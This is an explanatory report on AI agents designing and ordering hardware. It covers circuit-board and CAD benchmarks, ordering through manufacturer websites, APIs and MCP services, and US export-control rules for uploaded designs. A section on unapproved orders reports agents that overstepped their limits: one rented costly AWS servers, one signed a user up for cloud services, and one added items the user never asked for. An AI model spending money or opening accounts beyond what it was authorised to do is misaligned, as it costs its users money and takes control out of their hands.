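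| GPT-5.5, extra high | 4.58% | 21 | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high | 1.13% | 1 | 30% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 0% | 0 | – |

At medium effort, GPT-5.5 delivered a readable project for all 35 tasks, but almost none of them did what they should. At the highest effort, it delivered only 21 readable projects, but they were better. Its credit across all 35 tasks adds up to 1.75 boards' worth. The run cost about $183 at list prices, or roughly $5 per task. Each setup ran only once, so the small differences between setups could be luck.

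The most common faults were basic. Agents placed connectors with sensible labels, then left required pins unconnected, split one net into separate pieces of copper, or attached signals to the wrong pins. Some boards lacked a chip that the circuit couldn't work without, or had the chip but didn't power it properly. KiCad's checks can catch some of these faults if the schematic is right and the agent acts on the warnings.

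Web access made a large difference. In six further runs without it, using GPT-5.5 and two older models, the agents produced no gradable projects and scored zero. The paper concludes that its agents relied on finding public material. Since the original boards are also public, an agent with web access may have been able to find and adapt the design it had to reproduce, which makes the 4.58% result look even worse. But it is suspicious that models that can write many kinds of valid files failed all 210 attempts. Something in the setup may have caused the failures, and the paper doesn't treat these runs as a general measure of what models can do without the web.

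The caps on the scores are strict, so an adapter with two swapped pins gets a low score even if everything else is perfect. The low scores therefore don't mean that the boards were 95% wrong. An engineer with a soldering iron might fix such a board in ten minutes, but the strict score is probably more relevant for an agent that orders from a factory and has no one to repair the result.

These scores are all from spring 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out four months later, and newer models would very likely do better, perhaps much better. A high score still wouldn't prove that a board is ready to sell, because the simulator uses generic models of the chips and doesn't test heat, radio interference or electrical safety.

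### Why EEBench gives a much higher score

EEBench has 13 tasks in which a model designs an analogue or digital circuit and software simulates it. GPT-6 Astra scored 69.3%, give or take 10 points, Maya Posch reported in an article for the electronics site Hackaday, reposted by Fast Feed. That was about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Astra was cheaper and faster. Its developers caution that the benchmark doesn't yet show whether a model can lay out, manufacture and bring up a complete product (bringing up a board means powering it for the first time and finding its faults).

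EEBench therefore differs from EDA Bench mostly in what the model has to produce. EEBench requires only a correct circuit, while EDA Bench also requires the agent to lay out the copper on the board, and most of the faults that capped its scores were in that copper or at the connectors. The tools differ too. EEBench comes from atopile, a company whose software lets people and AI agents describe circuits in code. One of the benchmark's makers explained on Hacker News that they built it to choose a model for their own agent, and that atopile's software supplies the simulator and a solver that checks voltages, temperatures and tolerances. These tools give an agent precise feedback on a circuit, whereas the agents in EDA Bench had KiCad and a basic simulator and had to work out what to test.

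EEBench's scoring is also more forgiving. According to Quilter, 65% of the score is for technical performance and 35% is for keeping component costs close to those of a reference design. A model that scored 80% on the technical part and 49% on cost would get about 69% overall. So would a model that scored 60% on the technical part and 86% on cost, even though the first would be much better at engineering. EEBench also tested a model a generation newer than any in the published EDA Bench runs.

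Atopile sells an alternative to ordinary design software, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that models know more electronics than they can express in that software. The finding is still plausible, and fits Frazelle's experience with an agent that understood a data sheet's antenna requirements but put the sockets on backwards. *PCB-Bench* (2026), by Li, Chen, Yang and colleagues, includes about 3,700 text exercises on placement and routing. A good score on those would also show knowledge more than the ability to finish a board.

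So an agent that could do well on EEBench might draw a sound schematic for the air-quality sensor and still deliver a board that doesn't work. It could hire someone to do the layout or use specialised software.

### Boards that people actually made

Quilter makes software of this kind, and its Project Speedrun is the most impressive example of an AI-designed board that someone built and switched on. The project produced a small Linux computer on two boards. Together they carry 843 components, including a four-core processor and 2 gigabytes of memory, VentureBeat reported. Professional designers quoted 428 hours to lay out both boards by hand (238 for the baseboard and 190 for the processor module), according to the trade publication PCD&F. With Quilter's software, people spent 38.5 hours on the boards, 9% of the quoted time.

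Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that an engineer powered up the boards in his garage during a video call, and the software loaded on the first attempt. The memory ran at full speed, a demanding test because its signals must arrive within tiny fractions of a second of each other. The computer then ran a camera, a video display and a network connection at the same time, and several copies behaved alike. The design needed no respin (a corrected version sent back to the factory), while PCD&F notes that projects often allow for three to five.

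This is Quilter's account of its own product, and the company listed work still to do, including tests of radio interference, heat and long-term reliability. The boards follow a reference design from the chipmaker NXP, so the components and circuit were largely known to work, and the software's achievement was the layout. The layout engine learns by trial and error on artificial layout problems, proposes many candidate boards, and uses conventional physics software to reject bad ones. It isn't a language model, but an AI agent could in principle use it as a tool. The agent would still have to do those 38.5 hours of human work or find somebody who could.

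Frazelle's boards are closer to what a general-purpose agent does alone. She ordered both from JLCPCB and hadn't tested either when she posted again on September 9, but further review had found more problems. One friend pointed out that the schematic was a grid of components with labelled pins, which KiCad accepts but people can't follow. She had the agent redraw it by function and confirm that the connections hadn't changed. Two friends also questioned why such simple boards needed four copper layers. The agent had followed the first recommendation in the chipmaker's guide, which also explains how to use two layers, and Frazelle decided to switch. Four layers would have worked in principle, but she would have paid for the extra layers on every later order.

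The hobbyist with the Arduino adapter had a harder time. The board has 314 connections, and he spent about 18 hours on its fourth version, including writing it up. An AI review took fifteen minutes to find a resistor that would have made one chip drive its signals backwards, an error the same model had introduced three weeks earlier. Then the factory rejected the files because some copper appeared to be less than 0.1 mm apart. His own checking software reported 121 spacing faults whatever settings he used. The AI agent suggested several plausible explanations, but all of them were wrong. After about six hours, he worked out that the software was flagging copper that was supposed to touch. The factory accepted the board once he increased the spacing.

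Other people report easier successes. One reader who commented on Posch's article had used Anthropic's Fable model to design three modestly complex boards, giving it only empty KiCad files. All three worked first time, while boards the reader designs by hand usually need at least one respin or some repair. Someone on Hacker News designed and ordered a board in an hour with an AI agent, and it worked after some soldering to fix its mistakes. Another person asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a circuit that shows a stored picture on a monitor. That board cost $6 to make and needed one added wire, but the person had done the routing themselves. A maker of simple boards for drone video equipment said an AI-designed one worked exactly as intended. Others in the same discussion said AI layouts had been terrible every time they tried.

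These cases are self-selected. People with a working board have a reason to post about it, and many of those with a dead one presumably don't bother. They also pick projects they expect to succeed. The reports are good evidence that agents can design simple boards that work, but they give almost no indication of how often. They don't contradict EDA Bench, since most of its boards are harder, its published runs used older models, and its grader can't repair a board as a person can by soldering on a missing wire. In nearly every case, a person who knew some electronics looked at the design before ordering or repaired the board afterwards.

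### Mechanical parts

The sensor also needs a case. An AI agent usually designs solid parts by writing CAD as code, a short program that builds the shape step by step. The program might draw a rectangle, stretch it into a block, hollow it out and cut an opening for the USB socket. Frazelle modelled the enclosures for her planned wall panel and remote in KCL, a CAD programming language from Zoo, where she works. The agent runs the program to produce a model, which it can export as a STEP file for the factory.

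Code suits a language model because dimensions can depend on each other. The width of the case might be

case width = board width + 2 × (gap + wall thickness)

A case for a 60 mm board, with a 0.4 mm gap on each side and 2 mm walls, measures 64.8 mm on the outside. If the board grows by 5 mm, the agent changes one number and the case model updates to fit. KiCad can also export the board as a solid model, so the agent can place it inside the case model and measure where the socket ends up.

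The gap between the board and its case has to allow for manufacturing errors. JLCPCB may cut the board up to 0.2 mm too large, and a small resin case from JLC3DP may come out 0.2 mm too tight. For a 60 mm board to fit even if both errors occur, the space inside the case has to be at least 60.4 mm wide in the design, and a bit more if somebody has to slide the board in by hand.

Errors add up when several parts meet. The position of the USB opening relative to the plug depends on where the socket sits on the board, where the board sits on its screws, where the screw posts stand in the case, and where the opening is. If each can be off by 0.2 mm, the opening could miss by 0.8 mm. Errors rarely all go in the same direction, so factories making thousands of cases often combine them as the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives 0.4 mm here. An agent ordering one case can't rely on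 averages, so it should probably allow for the full 0.8 mm, since a slightly loose opening does no harm and a tight one ruins the case.

The agent also has to think about how a tool reaches each surface. A milling cutter works from outside and needs a clear path, so it can't carve a wide chamber behind a narrow hole. A deep, narrow slot needs a long, thin cutter, which bends and leaves a rough wall. Injection-moulded parts need slightly sloping sides, or they stick in the mould. Manufacturability reviews catch many of these problems, but not a screw under an overhang where no screwdriver can reach it.

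CAD software can check whether two parts fit by placing them together and calculating the volume where they overlap, which should be zero. Cases are easier to verify than circuit boards because many of their possible faults are geometric, and a program can measure them. But the model must be complete, and checking for overlap isn't enough to show that the parts can be assembled and handled. A board may fit inside a closed case but have no way in. A cable that looks long enough on screen may be too stiff to bend as needed, and a plug may fit its socket but leave no room for fingers.

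The published tests of AI-written CAD mostly measure shape. GPT-6 Astra's launch post reported results on BenchCAD, in which an AI model sees pictures of an object and writes code to reproduce it. *EDA Bench* notes that earlier benchmarks such as CadEval and CAD Arena judge whether a CAD model is geometrically valid and looks like what the prompt asked for. The right shape is necessary, but none of these tests measures whether a part will work once built, such as whether a motor bracket will crack when the motor starts.

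To predict that, an agent can run free software that does finite-element analysis well. This method divides a part into thousands of small cells and calculates the stress in each. The hard part is describing the situation correctly. The agent has to know how heavy the motor is, how hard it jerks when it starts, how much it vibrates and how firmly the screws hold the bracket to the wall. If it leaves out the vibration, the bracket may break after a month even though the calculation showed it was safe. A similar mistake for a sensor case might be leaving out the impact when someone drops it.

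Hobbyists also report mixed results. One commenter on Hacker News found AI helpful for tuning a 3D printer but got confident nonsense when asking for a printable part. The comment doesn't name a model, so it may describe an old one. An agent can at least test a case cheaply by ordering a rough 3D print before paying for a machined or moulded version, though somebody still has to put the board inside and plug in the cable.

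## Getting a quote, placing the order and paying

An AI agent with a finished design file can get a price for most parts within seconds, often without an account. To buy the part, the agent also needs a service that accepts orders from software and somebody who will take responsibility for the order and pay for it. By late 2026, agents could fill in nearly the whole order, but in the documented examples a person completed the last step.

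### How software sets a price

The motor bracket starts as a flat steel shape with four holes. Quoting software can measure the length of all the cuts and estimate the laser's time as

T = L/v + nt

where L is the total length of the cuts, v the cutting speed, n the number of separate outlines, and t the time the laser needs to pierce the sheet before each one. Suppose the outline and holes add up to 575 mm, the laser cuts 50 mm per second, and each of the five pierces takes half a second. The job takes 14 seconds. If the machine costs $150 an hour to run, that is 58 cents.

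Most of the price covers work that hardly depends on the part's shape, such as loading the sheet, sorting the pieces and packing the box. A simple model of the price per part is S/N + u, where S is the fixed cost of the order, N the quantity and u the cost of each part. SendCutSend's small aluminium plate, at $11.21 for one and $5.58 each for ten, would give S = $6.26 and u = $4.95. The model predicts $5.02 each for a hundred, but SendCutSend charges $4.05, so its real formula presumably includes a further volume discount.

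Machined parts are harder to price. The volume of metal to remove gives a first estimate, but a deep pocket needs a slow, thin cutter, and a worker has to turn the block over to reach the other side. Xometry therefore trains its models on past jobs. CIMdata's *Xometry Releases Comprehensive Upgrades to Its AI Model Architecture* (2026) summarises the company's July announcement of new models, which also take into account the finish and whether the part is one of several in a job. Xometry says they predict machining costs about 15% more accurately. They also give a range of likely costs instead of a single figure. A plain plate might cost $40 to $45 to make, and a part with deep pockets $60 to $150. Xometry sets its price before it finds a workshop, so it takes on more risk when the range is wide.

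The upgrade also includes software that infers a part's material and likely industry, then recommends a process. For example, it might identify an aerospace component and infer that it probably needs tighter tolerances. Buyers accept the recommendation more than 85% of the time. Xometry's software therefore now guesses, to some extent, what a part is for, although the announcement presents this as a way to help buyers.

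Cost isn't the only thing that sets the price. According to Digital Engineering 24/7, a trade magazine, Xometry also estimates how each customer will respond to different prices, using the part's geometry, the options chosen and the customer's own history. If c is the expected cost and A(p) the chance that the customer buys at price p, the expected profit is

(p − c) × A(p)

and a seller would normally choose the price that makes this largest. For a part that costs $60, a 70% chance of selling at $90 is worth $21, and a 50% chance of selling at $100 is worth only $20. Two customers may therefore see different prices for the same file. An agent could protect its user by getting quotes from several services, which most people probably can't be bothered to do for one bracket.

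### Which jobs go to a human estimator

Software can price only the kinds of jobs it has data for. Staff still price large production runs, complex assemblies and oversized parts, and Xometry treats unusual materials as custom requests.

Automatic quotes are covering more kinds of work. Xometry (2025) introduced them for injection moulding in the United States that October, after a launch in Europe, and said this cut the wait from days to minutes. It also plans to add more machining materials to its instant quotes, using what it has learned from custom requests.

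Contract manufacturers still do much of this work by hand. To quote for the air-quality sensor, an estimator has to find the price and stock of every component, then estimate how long workers will take to assemble and test the sensor. Luminovo, a German company, sells software that helps with the component research. Evertiq's *Luminovo opens its supply chain platform to AI assistants* (2026) reported that the company opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot in November, so that factories can ask questions about their own supply data in plain language. Factories may soon have AI agents draft their replies to emailed quote requests, including requests from other agents.

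### Ordering through the website

The simplest way for an agent to order is to use the same web pages as any other customer. SendCutSend encourages this with an ordering guide written for AI agents and two data files that it updates daily. The files cover 178 materials, 151 hardware items such as threaded inserts, and 25 finishes.

According to the SendCutSend guide, an agent uploads the file, confirms its units, picks a material and thickness, adds services such as bending, and puts the part in the cart. It needs an account only at checkout. An agent that selects inches for a drawing in millimetres will get a quote for a part 25.4 times too large in each direction. Under the guide, agents should also wait at least a second between requests and should not automate checkout without the user's explicit authorisation. The guide describes no way to check that authorisation.

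Adom's *Fusion JLCPCB Export* shows an agent taking a circuit board most of the way through an order. Adom makes software that connects agents to design programs and browsers. A user with a small four-layer battery charger open in Fusion, Autodesk's design program, gave the agent one prompt. The agent exported the Gerber files, the bill of materials and the component positions, then uploaded them to JLCPCB in the user's own browser. JLCPCB's site priced the bare board without a login but required one for assembly, and the agent could sign in for the user.

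The site found no match for some jumpers and mounting pads, and the agent could look for replacements or mark those parts to be left off the board. The site then showed a picture of every component on the board, so that any facing the wrong way could be spotted. The total came to $106.57, and the agent stopped at the "Save to Cart" button because it had been prompted to stop there. Adom's demonstration ends at that point, so it doesn't show whether the board worked.

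Even so, this would have solved an old complaint. In 2023, npry wrote in *oneclick jlc* that every design change meant clicking through JLCPCB's pages again, and that there was no way to automate an order for a complete assembled board. An agent can now do the clicking without JLCPCB having to build anything new.

This route is unreliable, though, because a redesigned page can confuse an agent and some offers aren't available on the website. Frazelle found in September that JLCPCB had restricted its $2 circuit-board deal to customers who order through its desktop app.

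### Official ordering interfaces

An application programming interface (API) lets one program send requests to another without going through a web page. JLCPCB offers two levels of API access, and the basic level only returns prices. The higher level also lets customers upload files, place orders and track them, and is for companies that import from JLCPCB regularly and can meet a monthly order volume. JLCPCB reviews each applicant's past orders, company and business situation, and rejects some applicants. It says it won't see any information about its partners' customers, so the partner may be the only company that knows who wanted the board.

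JLCPCB's *JLC API Platform* lists interfaces for circuit boards, solder stencils, 3D prints and components. Assembly isn't listed separately, although JLCPCB advertises the circuit-board interface as covering everything it can do. For 3D prints, JLC3DP wants partners with substantial experience of importing printed parts from China. This condition excludes an agent with a new account, but it wouldn't stop an approved company from letting an agent use its access.

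Xometry's public developer interface is for the workshops that make the parts. It provides details of accepted jobs, part files, production statuses and, with extra approval, new job offers. Xometry asks applicants for their partner name. A workshop could use the interface to automate its Xometry work. Buyers can't use it to place orders, though large buyers may have private arrangements.

Fractory, which sells custom metal parts, is planning an MCP server but had only a waiting list in August 2026. It was still asking customers what the server should do first, such as get prices, check open orders or reorder parts a team had bought before.

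### Intermediaries built for agents

Three newer projects try to give agents a single point of access to many factories or machines. The Agent Fabrication Network is the closest to a working shop. According to Drio's *Agent Fabrication Network (UFP) MCP server*, a July 2026 listing of the network's functions, an agent can send a design file and get back ranked offers from several suppliers for 3D prints, machined parts, sheet metal or stickers. The network doesn't offer circuit boards. The agent can narrow the offers by deadline, budget or country, and ask for the same part in another material.

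When the user picks an offer, the agent gets a payment link to pass on. The user enters an address and pays, and the network then places the order with the supplier. An agent with a browser and card details might be able to fill in the payment page itself, but the network's instructions assign this step to the user. They also require the agent to confirm any answer to the manufacturer's questions with the user before sending it.

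Kiln (2026) mainly controls 3D printers that the user already owns. It can also pass a job to Craftcloud, which collects quotes from more than 150 printing services. Kiln charges a 5% fee, capped at $200 per order, and the outside provider remains the "merchant of record", the business legally responsible for the sale. Before a local print starts, the agent has to show the user a preview and supply a single-use confirmation code, although advanced users can switch this off. Kiln's white paper describes how this should work but does not report on parts that customers have received.

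The third project, a2a2p, reviews a specification and estimates its price. In the example from Glama's *a2a2p*, someone asks for an outdoor bracket in PLA, a common printing plastic, and is warned that sunlight will degrade it. Nobody can order through a2a2p. As of August 2026, its best result with a real supplier was a $1.40 estimate from the printing company Slant 3D. The a2a2p developers stress that this was neither a quote nor an order. They require every price to be labeled as a model's estimate, a supplier's estimate, or a supplier's commitment. This is a good rule because an agent might otherwise mistake an estimate for a quote and spend its user's money on that basis.

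A2a2p's developers think the bottleneck for everyone is that too few manufacturers have quoting systems other programs can use. The terms at JLCPCB and Xometry fit that view. The dates below are those of the latest available information.

| Service | What the interface does | Who may use it | What a person still does | Evidence of delivered parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SendCutSend website and agent guide | Prices and sells parts through web pages | Anyone for prices, account holders for orders | Authorises checkout | Established factory; no documented order by an unsupervised agent (April 2026) |
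| JLCPCB ordering API | Quotes, orders and tracks boards, stencils and 3D prints | Companies that JLCPCB approves | Applies, connects the software and funds the orders | Established factory; no documented use by an AI agent (August 2026) |
| Xometry developer API | Handles jobs, part files, statuses and job offers | Supplier workshops | Buys through the website or sales staff | Established marketplace, but the API isn't for buyers |
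| Fractory MCP server | Undecided | Nobody yet | Everything | Announced only (August 2026) |
| Agent Fabrication Network | Compares offers, creates orders, relays questions | Users of AI assistants that support MCP | Chooses, gives an address, pays, confirms answers | No documented delivery (July 2026) |
| Kiln | Runs the user's printers, sends jobs to Craftcloud | Anyone who installs it | Approves previews, buys from the outside provider | No documented delivery (April 2026) |
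| a2a2p | Reviews designs and estimates prices | Anyone, without an account | Orders somewhere else | None; no ordering (August 2026) |

### What Autodesk's Fusion server connects

Autodesk released an official MCP server for Fusion in May 2026. It lets an outside agent work on a model while the program is open, for example by changing a dimension. A second server, released in July, gives agents access to projects, folders and file permissions stored online. *Autodesk Opens Fusion to AI Agents as SendCutSend Banks $110 Million* (2026) argues that these servers, together with instant quoting, let software take a part from idea to object without a person involved in every step.

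Fusion covers only the first half of that path. With its server, an agent can edit and check the bracket in the same program an engineer uses. The agent then has to upload the exported file to SendCutSend's website, since the company describes its quote page as "web UI, not an API". Xometry's published developer interface serves workshops, although the article cites the company's documentation for AI agents as a sign that the ordering side is ready.

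Agents can also work with other companies' design programs. *OwlCAD Brings Built-In AI and MCP Connectivity to Cloud CAD* (Stevenson, 2026) describes connecting an agent to Fusion, SOLIDWORKS or FreeCAD through MCP as the usual way to use AI in design. Onshape has a server through which an agent can write code for a new shape, run it and correct the errors. Independent programmers built servers for Fusion before Autodesk did, some with more functions than Autodesk's. Autodesk's version probably matters most to companies that wouldn't install an independent programmer's add-in.

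### Questions after payment

According to *Autodesk Opens Fusion to AI Agents as SendCutSend Banks $110 Million*, staff at SendCutSend and Xometry check files after the customer orders and get in touch if they can't make the part. The article describes this as the main remaining obstacle for agents. A hardware agent waits days for each failure and pays for material, machine time and freight, whereas a coding agent can fail a thousand times for almost nothing.

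An agent can catch many problems before it pays. Onshape (2022) described a Xometry add-in that gave prices and manufacturability advice inside the design program, and SendCutSend's data files list the bend radius and shortest foldable edge for each material. But the factory may still reject a job that passes these checks.

The factory's questions are often simple. JLCPCB emailed one hobbyist to ask which way round to fit the only chip on a board. JLCPCB's drawing had the chip's orientation dot at the top right, and the hobbyist replied with a screenshot showing that it belonged at the top left. An agent with access to the email account could have done the same. But if the agent had put the wrong orientation in the file, it might repeat the mistake in its reply, so it should answer from the chip's data sheet. The Agent Fabrication Network passes on only plain text without links, so its users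 couldn't send the screenshot.

After another hobbyist placed an order, JLCPCB asked for a further $15 to cut slots between boards that shared a panel, a charge the website hadn't included in its price. An agent could easily understand the request, but it would need permission to spend more than its user had approved.

The agent can answer some of the factory's questions only if it knows what the part is for. For example, if the factory has run out of one aluminium alloy and offers another, the agent needs to know what the bracket will hold and where. A2a2p's specification keeps the part's purpose with the order because an agent with only the design file would have to guess.

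OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published on November 3, 2026, presents a device that GPT-6 Astra designed for talking to OpenAI's coding agent. *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra从头设计硬件* (2026), a Chinese news report by 凤凰网科技, says that two employees ran the work as a side project and that Astra finished the case, circuit board and software in under a week without anyone editing the design directly. It also says that a contract manufacturer built a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

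This is strong evidence that a real factory can make an AI-designed device. But OpenAI said the design would need several more rounds of review and changes before production, because Astra hadn't always allowed for the manufacturer's limits, the tolerances or the details of assembly, which are the things a factory's engineers ask about. The news report doesn't identify who dealt with the manufacturer, and OpenAI's staff and reputation presumably made those dealings much easier than they would be for an unknown agent.

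### Whose name goes on the order

An order needs an account holder, a payer and a recipient with a delivery address. If the parts cross a border, it also needs an importer, who is legally responsible for declaring the goods and paying any duty. An AI agent is not a legal person, so a person or company has to fill each role, and the same one can fill all four.

The agent can still do the paperwork. The minipadkb build guide, for a small device that hobbyists order from JLCPCB, tells buyers to choose a customs description before they pay and suggests "Programmable Controller". An agent could select that from the menu. If the description were wrong, customs officers would raise it with the importer.

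### Orders that nobody approved

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of an AI agent ordering a custom-made part without a person's approval. Agents have spent money on other things without approval. In May, an agent scanning a hobby computer network rented five large servers from Amazon Web Services and ran up a bill of $6,531.30 in 24 hours (Cross, 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). A server for $5 to $10 a month could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services* (Smith, 2026) describes a software executive who asked an agent to fix a problem on his computer and found that it had also signed him up for cloud services.

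Cloud accounts make this easy because the provider bills the customer later. A manufacturing website normally takes payment for each order, which gives a person a chance to notice the charge. A company that connected an agent to JLCPCB's ordering interface and paid from a standing balance would lose that safeguard unless it set its own spending limit.

People can also approve orders with very little checking. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes a technology investor who, in November, checked out a grocery cart that his agent had filled and received 72 eggs that weren't on his list. Someone who can't read a circuit diagram would be much less likely to notice a wrong chip on JLCPCB's final screen than unwanted eggs in a grocery cart, and would be approving little more than the price.

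The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. A busy factory may not easily tell an agent working in its user's browser from the user, and nobody would have much reason to report a successful order.

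## Export-control law for uploaded designs and finished parts

An AI agent may break export-control law just by uploading a drawing to a factory abroad. These laws restrict which goods can leave a country, who can receive them and for what use, and they treat some design files much like the goods themselves. They don't restrict most custom parts, but someone has to check whether they restrict a given part, and that often depends on facts that aren't in the design file.

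### The two American regimes

The United States has two main sets of export-control rules. The State Department runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover almost everything else, including civilian items that also have military uses ("dual-use" goods).

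The ITAR apply to items on the US Munitions List. According to the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022), the State Department decides what goes on the list, with the Defense Department's agreement. The list includes firearms, missiles, warships and military night-vision equipment, as well as technical data, such as the drawings a factory would need to make them. One listed part brings the whole product under the ITAR, according to Stony Brook University's summary of the rules, so a camera drone with a single listed sensor would count as a military item.

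Anyone in the business of making defence articles in the United States has to register with the State Department. Under the text that FindLaw reproduces, making one article once is enough to require registration, even if the maker never exports anything. Exporting also requires a licence, and eCFR's *Licenses for the Export and Temporary Import of Defense Articles* allows only registered applicants to apply for one. Having a defence article made abroad requires a further agreement, which the State Department must approve. China is under a US arms embargo, which effectively rules out using a Chinese factory.

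The EAR reach much further. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover nearly every item in the United States and American-made items anywhere else. The steel motor bracket is therefore subject to the EAR, but an item can be subject to them without needing a licence. The items most likely to need one are on the Commerce Control List, which describes them in detail, often with numerical thresholds. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends on why the government controls it and where it is going.

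A part on neither list is classified as EAR99, and an exporter can send it to most countries without a licence. The main exceptions are embargoed countries, restricted recipients and certain forbidden uses.

Military and civilian items are not split cleanly between the two lists, since the Commerce list includes drawings for some military electronics. It can also be hard to tell which list a part belongs on. Both regimes cover many parts only because they were "specially designed" for a listed product. A bracket developed for a missile is probably controlled, unless nearly the same bracket is already used in an ordinary product. Screws, washers and springs are generally exempt from this rule.

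A part's shape alone doesn't show whether it is export-controlled, so quoting software or an agent that has only the STEP file can't classify it. An agent that knew the part's history could do most of the reading needed to classify it, and a company that is still unsure can ask the government for a ruling.

### Sending a file can be an export

The EAR define an export as any shipment or "transmission out of the United States", and the ITAR definition in CustomsMobile's *Export* uses the same words. An upload can therefore be an export even if no factory makes anything. Controlled technical data is design information that needs a government licence before it can go abroad or before some foreign nationals can see it. If an agent working for an American company uploads such data to a Chinese website to get a price, it has exported the data, even if it never places an order.

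Showing such data to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export, known as a "deemed export". A customer who chooses an American workshop may therefore still be exporting the data, because the machinist who reads the drawing may be a foreign national. *TDO for 3D Printer Sending Plans to China* (2022), a note from the law firm Hinckley Allen, advises customers to make sure that no foreign national works on a job whose drawings fall under the ITAR. Under the EAR, whether a licence is needed may depend on the person's nationality.

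End-to-end encryption provides a partial exception. Under eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, an engineer can store an unclassified, strongly encrypted drawing on a server in France, for example, if no third party has the key. She can't deliberately store it in China. The exception doesn't help much with getting a quote, because the factory has to open the file to price the part.

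### The Quickparts case

The US government's case against 3D Systems, an American 3D-printing company, shows how routine quoting can break these rules. Its on-demand unit, Quickparts, sold prototypes and small production runs made from drawings that customers uploaded to its website or emailed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to 3D Systems Corporation* describes how Quickparts, which had factories in the United States, also regularly sought prices abroad. Its American employees emailed customers' drawings to the company's office in Guangzhou, where staff got quotes from Chinese suppliers. Some of the drawings were for spacecraft and military electronics, and 3D Systems had no licence to send them.

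The customers didn't know that their controlled files were going to China. In November 2015, one of them warned Quickparts about possible violations and said it had also told the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $2.77 Million Penalty On 3d Printing Company* (2023) describes what was presumably the same customer, a defence contractor that came forward after a quotation showed that Quickparts planned to have the contractor's parts made in Asia. A Commerce Department agent explained the rules to a 3D Systems manager in April 2017, and the department sent a written warning the next day. 3D Systems still sent another controlled file to China in February 2018.

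The Commerce Department counted 19 violations, and 3D Systems admitted all of them:

| Violations | What the company did | When |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Emailed spacecraft drawings to China | October 2015 |
| 4 | Emailed drawings for spacecraft and military electronics to China, when it knew or had reason to know that it needed a licence | June 2016 to February 2018 |
| 4 | Stored emails containing controlled drawings on a server in Germany | January 2015 to June 2016 |
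| 1 | Failed to keep the required records | January 2015 to February 2018 |
| 8 | Shipped metal alloy powder worth about $182,000 to China | November 2016 to July 2019 |

The German violations are the most instructive for anyone automating this work. The server automatically copied the American employees' mailboxes, and storing the drawings in Germany without a licence was a violation even though the order doesn't allege that anyone there opened them.

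In February 2023, the government announced three settlements with 3D Systems. The largest, with the U.S. Department of State (2023), was for $20 million over alleged ITAR violations between 2012 and 2018. The department suspended half on condition that the company spend it on improving compliance. It also required an outside compliance officer for at least the first year and two external audits.

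Export Compliance Daily's *US Fines 3D Printing Company for Illegal Tech Exports, Including to China* reports that the State Department counted 132 violations by the company. The violations included sending data to Taiwan and letting employees from India and Britain work with it. The company had no formal export compliance programme until 2017.

The Commerce Department imposed a $2.77 million penalty on 3D Systems and ordered two more external audits, the first due within 12 months and the second within 34. It also imposed a suspended three-year export ban, which would take effect only if the company broke the terms.

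The third settlement, with the Justice Department, concerned work on military and NASA contracts from 2012 to 2017. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas' *3D Printing Company to Pay Up to $4.54 Million* (2023) explains that half of the $4.54 million was due only if 3D Systems failed to pay at least as much to the other two departments. If the company met every condition, it paid the government about $15 million and spent another $10 million on compliance. The Justice Department's claims remained allegations. 3D Systems had already sold Quickparts in September 2021.

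Like Quickparts, other prototyping companies have got into trouble over exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Temporary Denial Order Issued for Illegal Export* (2022) announced that three American firms, Quicksilver Manufacturing, Rapid Cut and U.S. Prototype, had lost their export privileges for 180 days. The Bureau accused them of sending drawings for satellite, rocket and defence prototypes to China. One customer had given Quicksilver about a dozen drawings and CAD files for parts of a prototype satellite, according to the Bureau's *Temporary Denial Order*. The Bureau renewed the ban in December 2022 and again in June 2023 (Federal Register, 2023).

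In the Quickparts case, employees forwarded the drawings by hand. Price-comparison software that sends every file to twenty suppliers could repeat that mistake twenty times in a minute, and the customer might see only the cheapest offer.

### Restricted buyers and forbidden uses

A part that needs no licence for its destination may still need one because of who will receive it. Exporters need a licence to send specified items to the companies, institutes and people on the Commerce Department's Entity List. For many of them, this requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 parts. A separate Military End-User List names certain military buyers. Americans also generally can't do business with anyone on the Treasury Department's sanctions list, even within the United States.

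A listed company might buy through a subsidiary. The Treasury has long dealt with this by extending its sanctions to any company at least 50% owned by sanctioned parties. On September 30, 2025, the Commerce Department adopted a similar "Affiliates Rule" for companies owned by parties on its own two lists. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) explains that the rule adds the owners' stakes together. It would cover a buyer owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another.

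The Affiliates Rule isn't in force as of December 2026. The government suspended it for a year in November 2025 as part of a trade arrangement with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027. For now, the Commerce Department's lists apply only to the companies and addresses on them, as Fenwick's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule* said of the original suspension. The Treasury's ownership rule still applies. The Affiliates Rule will take effect in January unless the government acts again, so an exporter that relies on the suspension may have to change its checks at short notice.

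The intended use can also trigger a licence requirement. An exporter needs a licence to send even an EAR99 part if it knows that the part is for a nuclear weapon, a missile or a chemical or biological weapon, or for certain military uses in some countries. An exporter can't always know how a part will be used, so the Bureau publishes "Know Your Customer" guidance with a list of red flags, such as a buyer who won't say what the goods are for, a product that doesn't fit the buyer's business, or a freight company named as the final destination. An exporter that notices a red flag has to resolve it before shipping, and it can't protect itself by avoiding information. If there is no red flag, it can generally take the customer's word.

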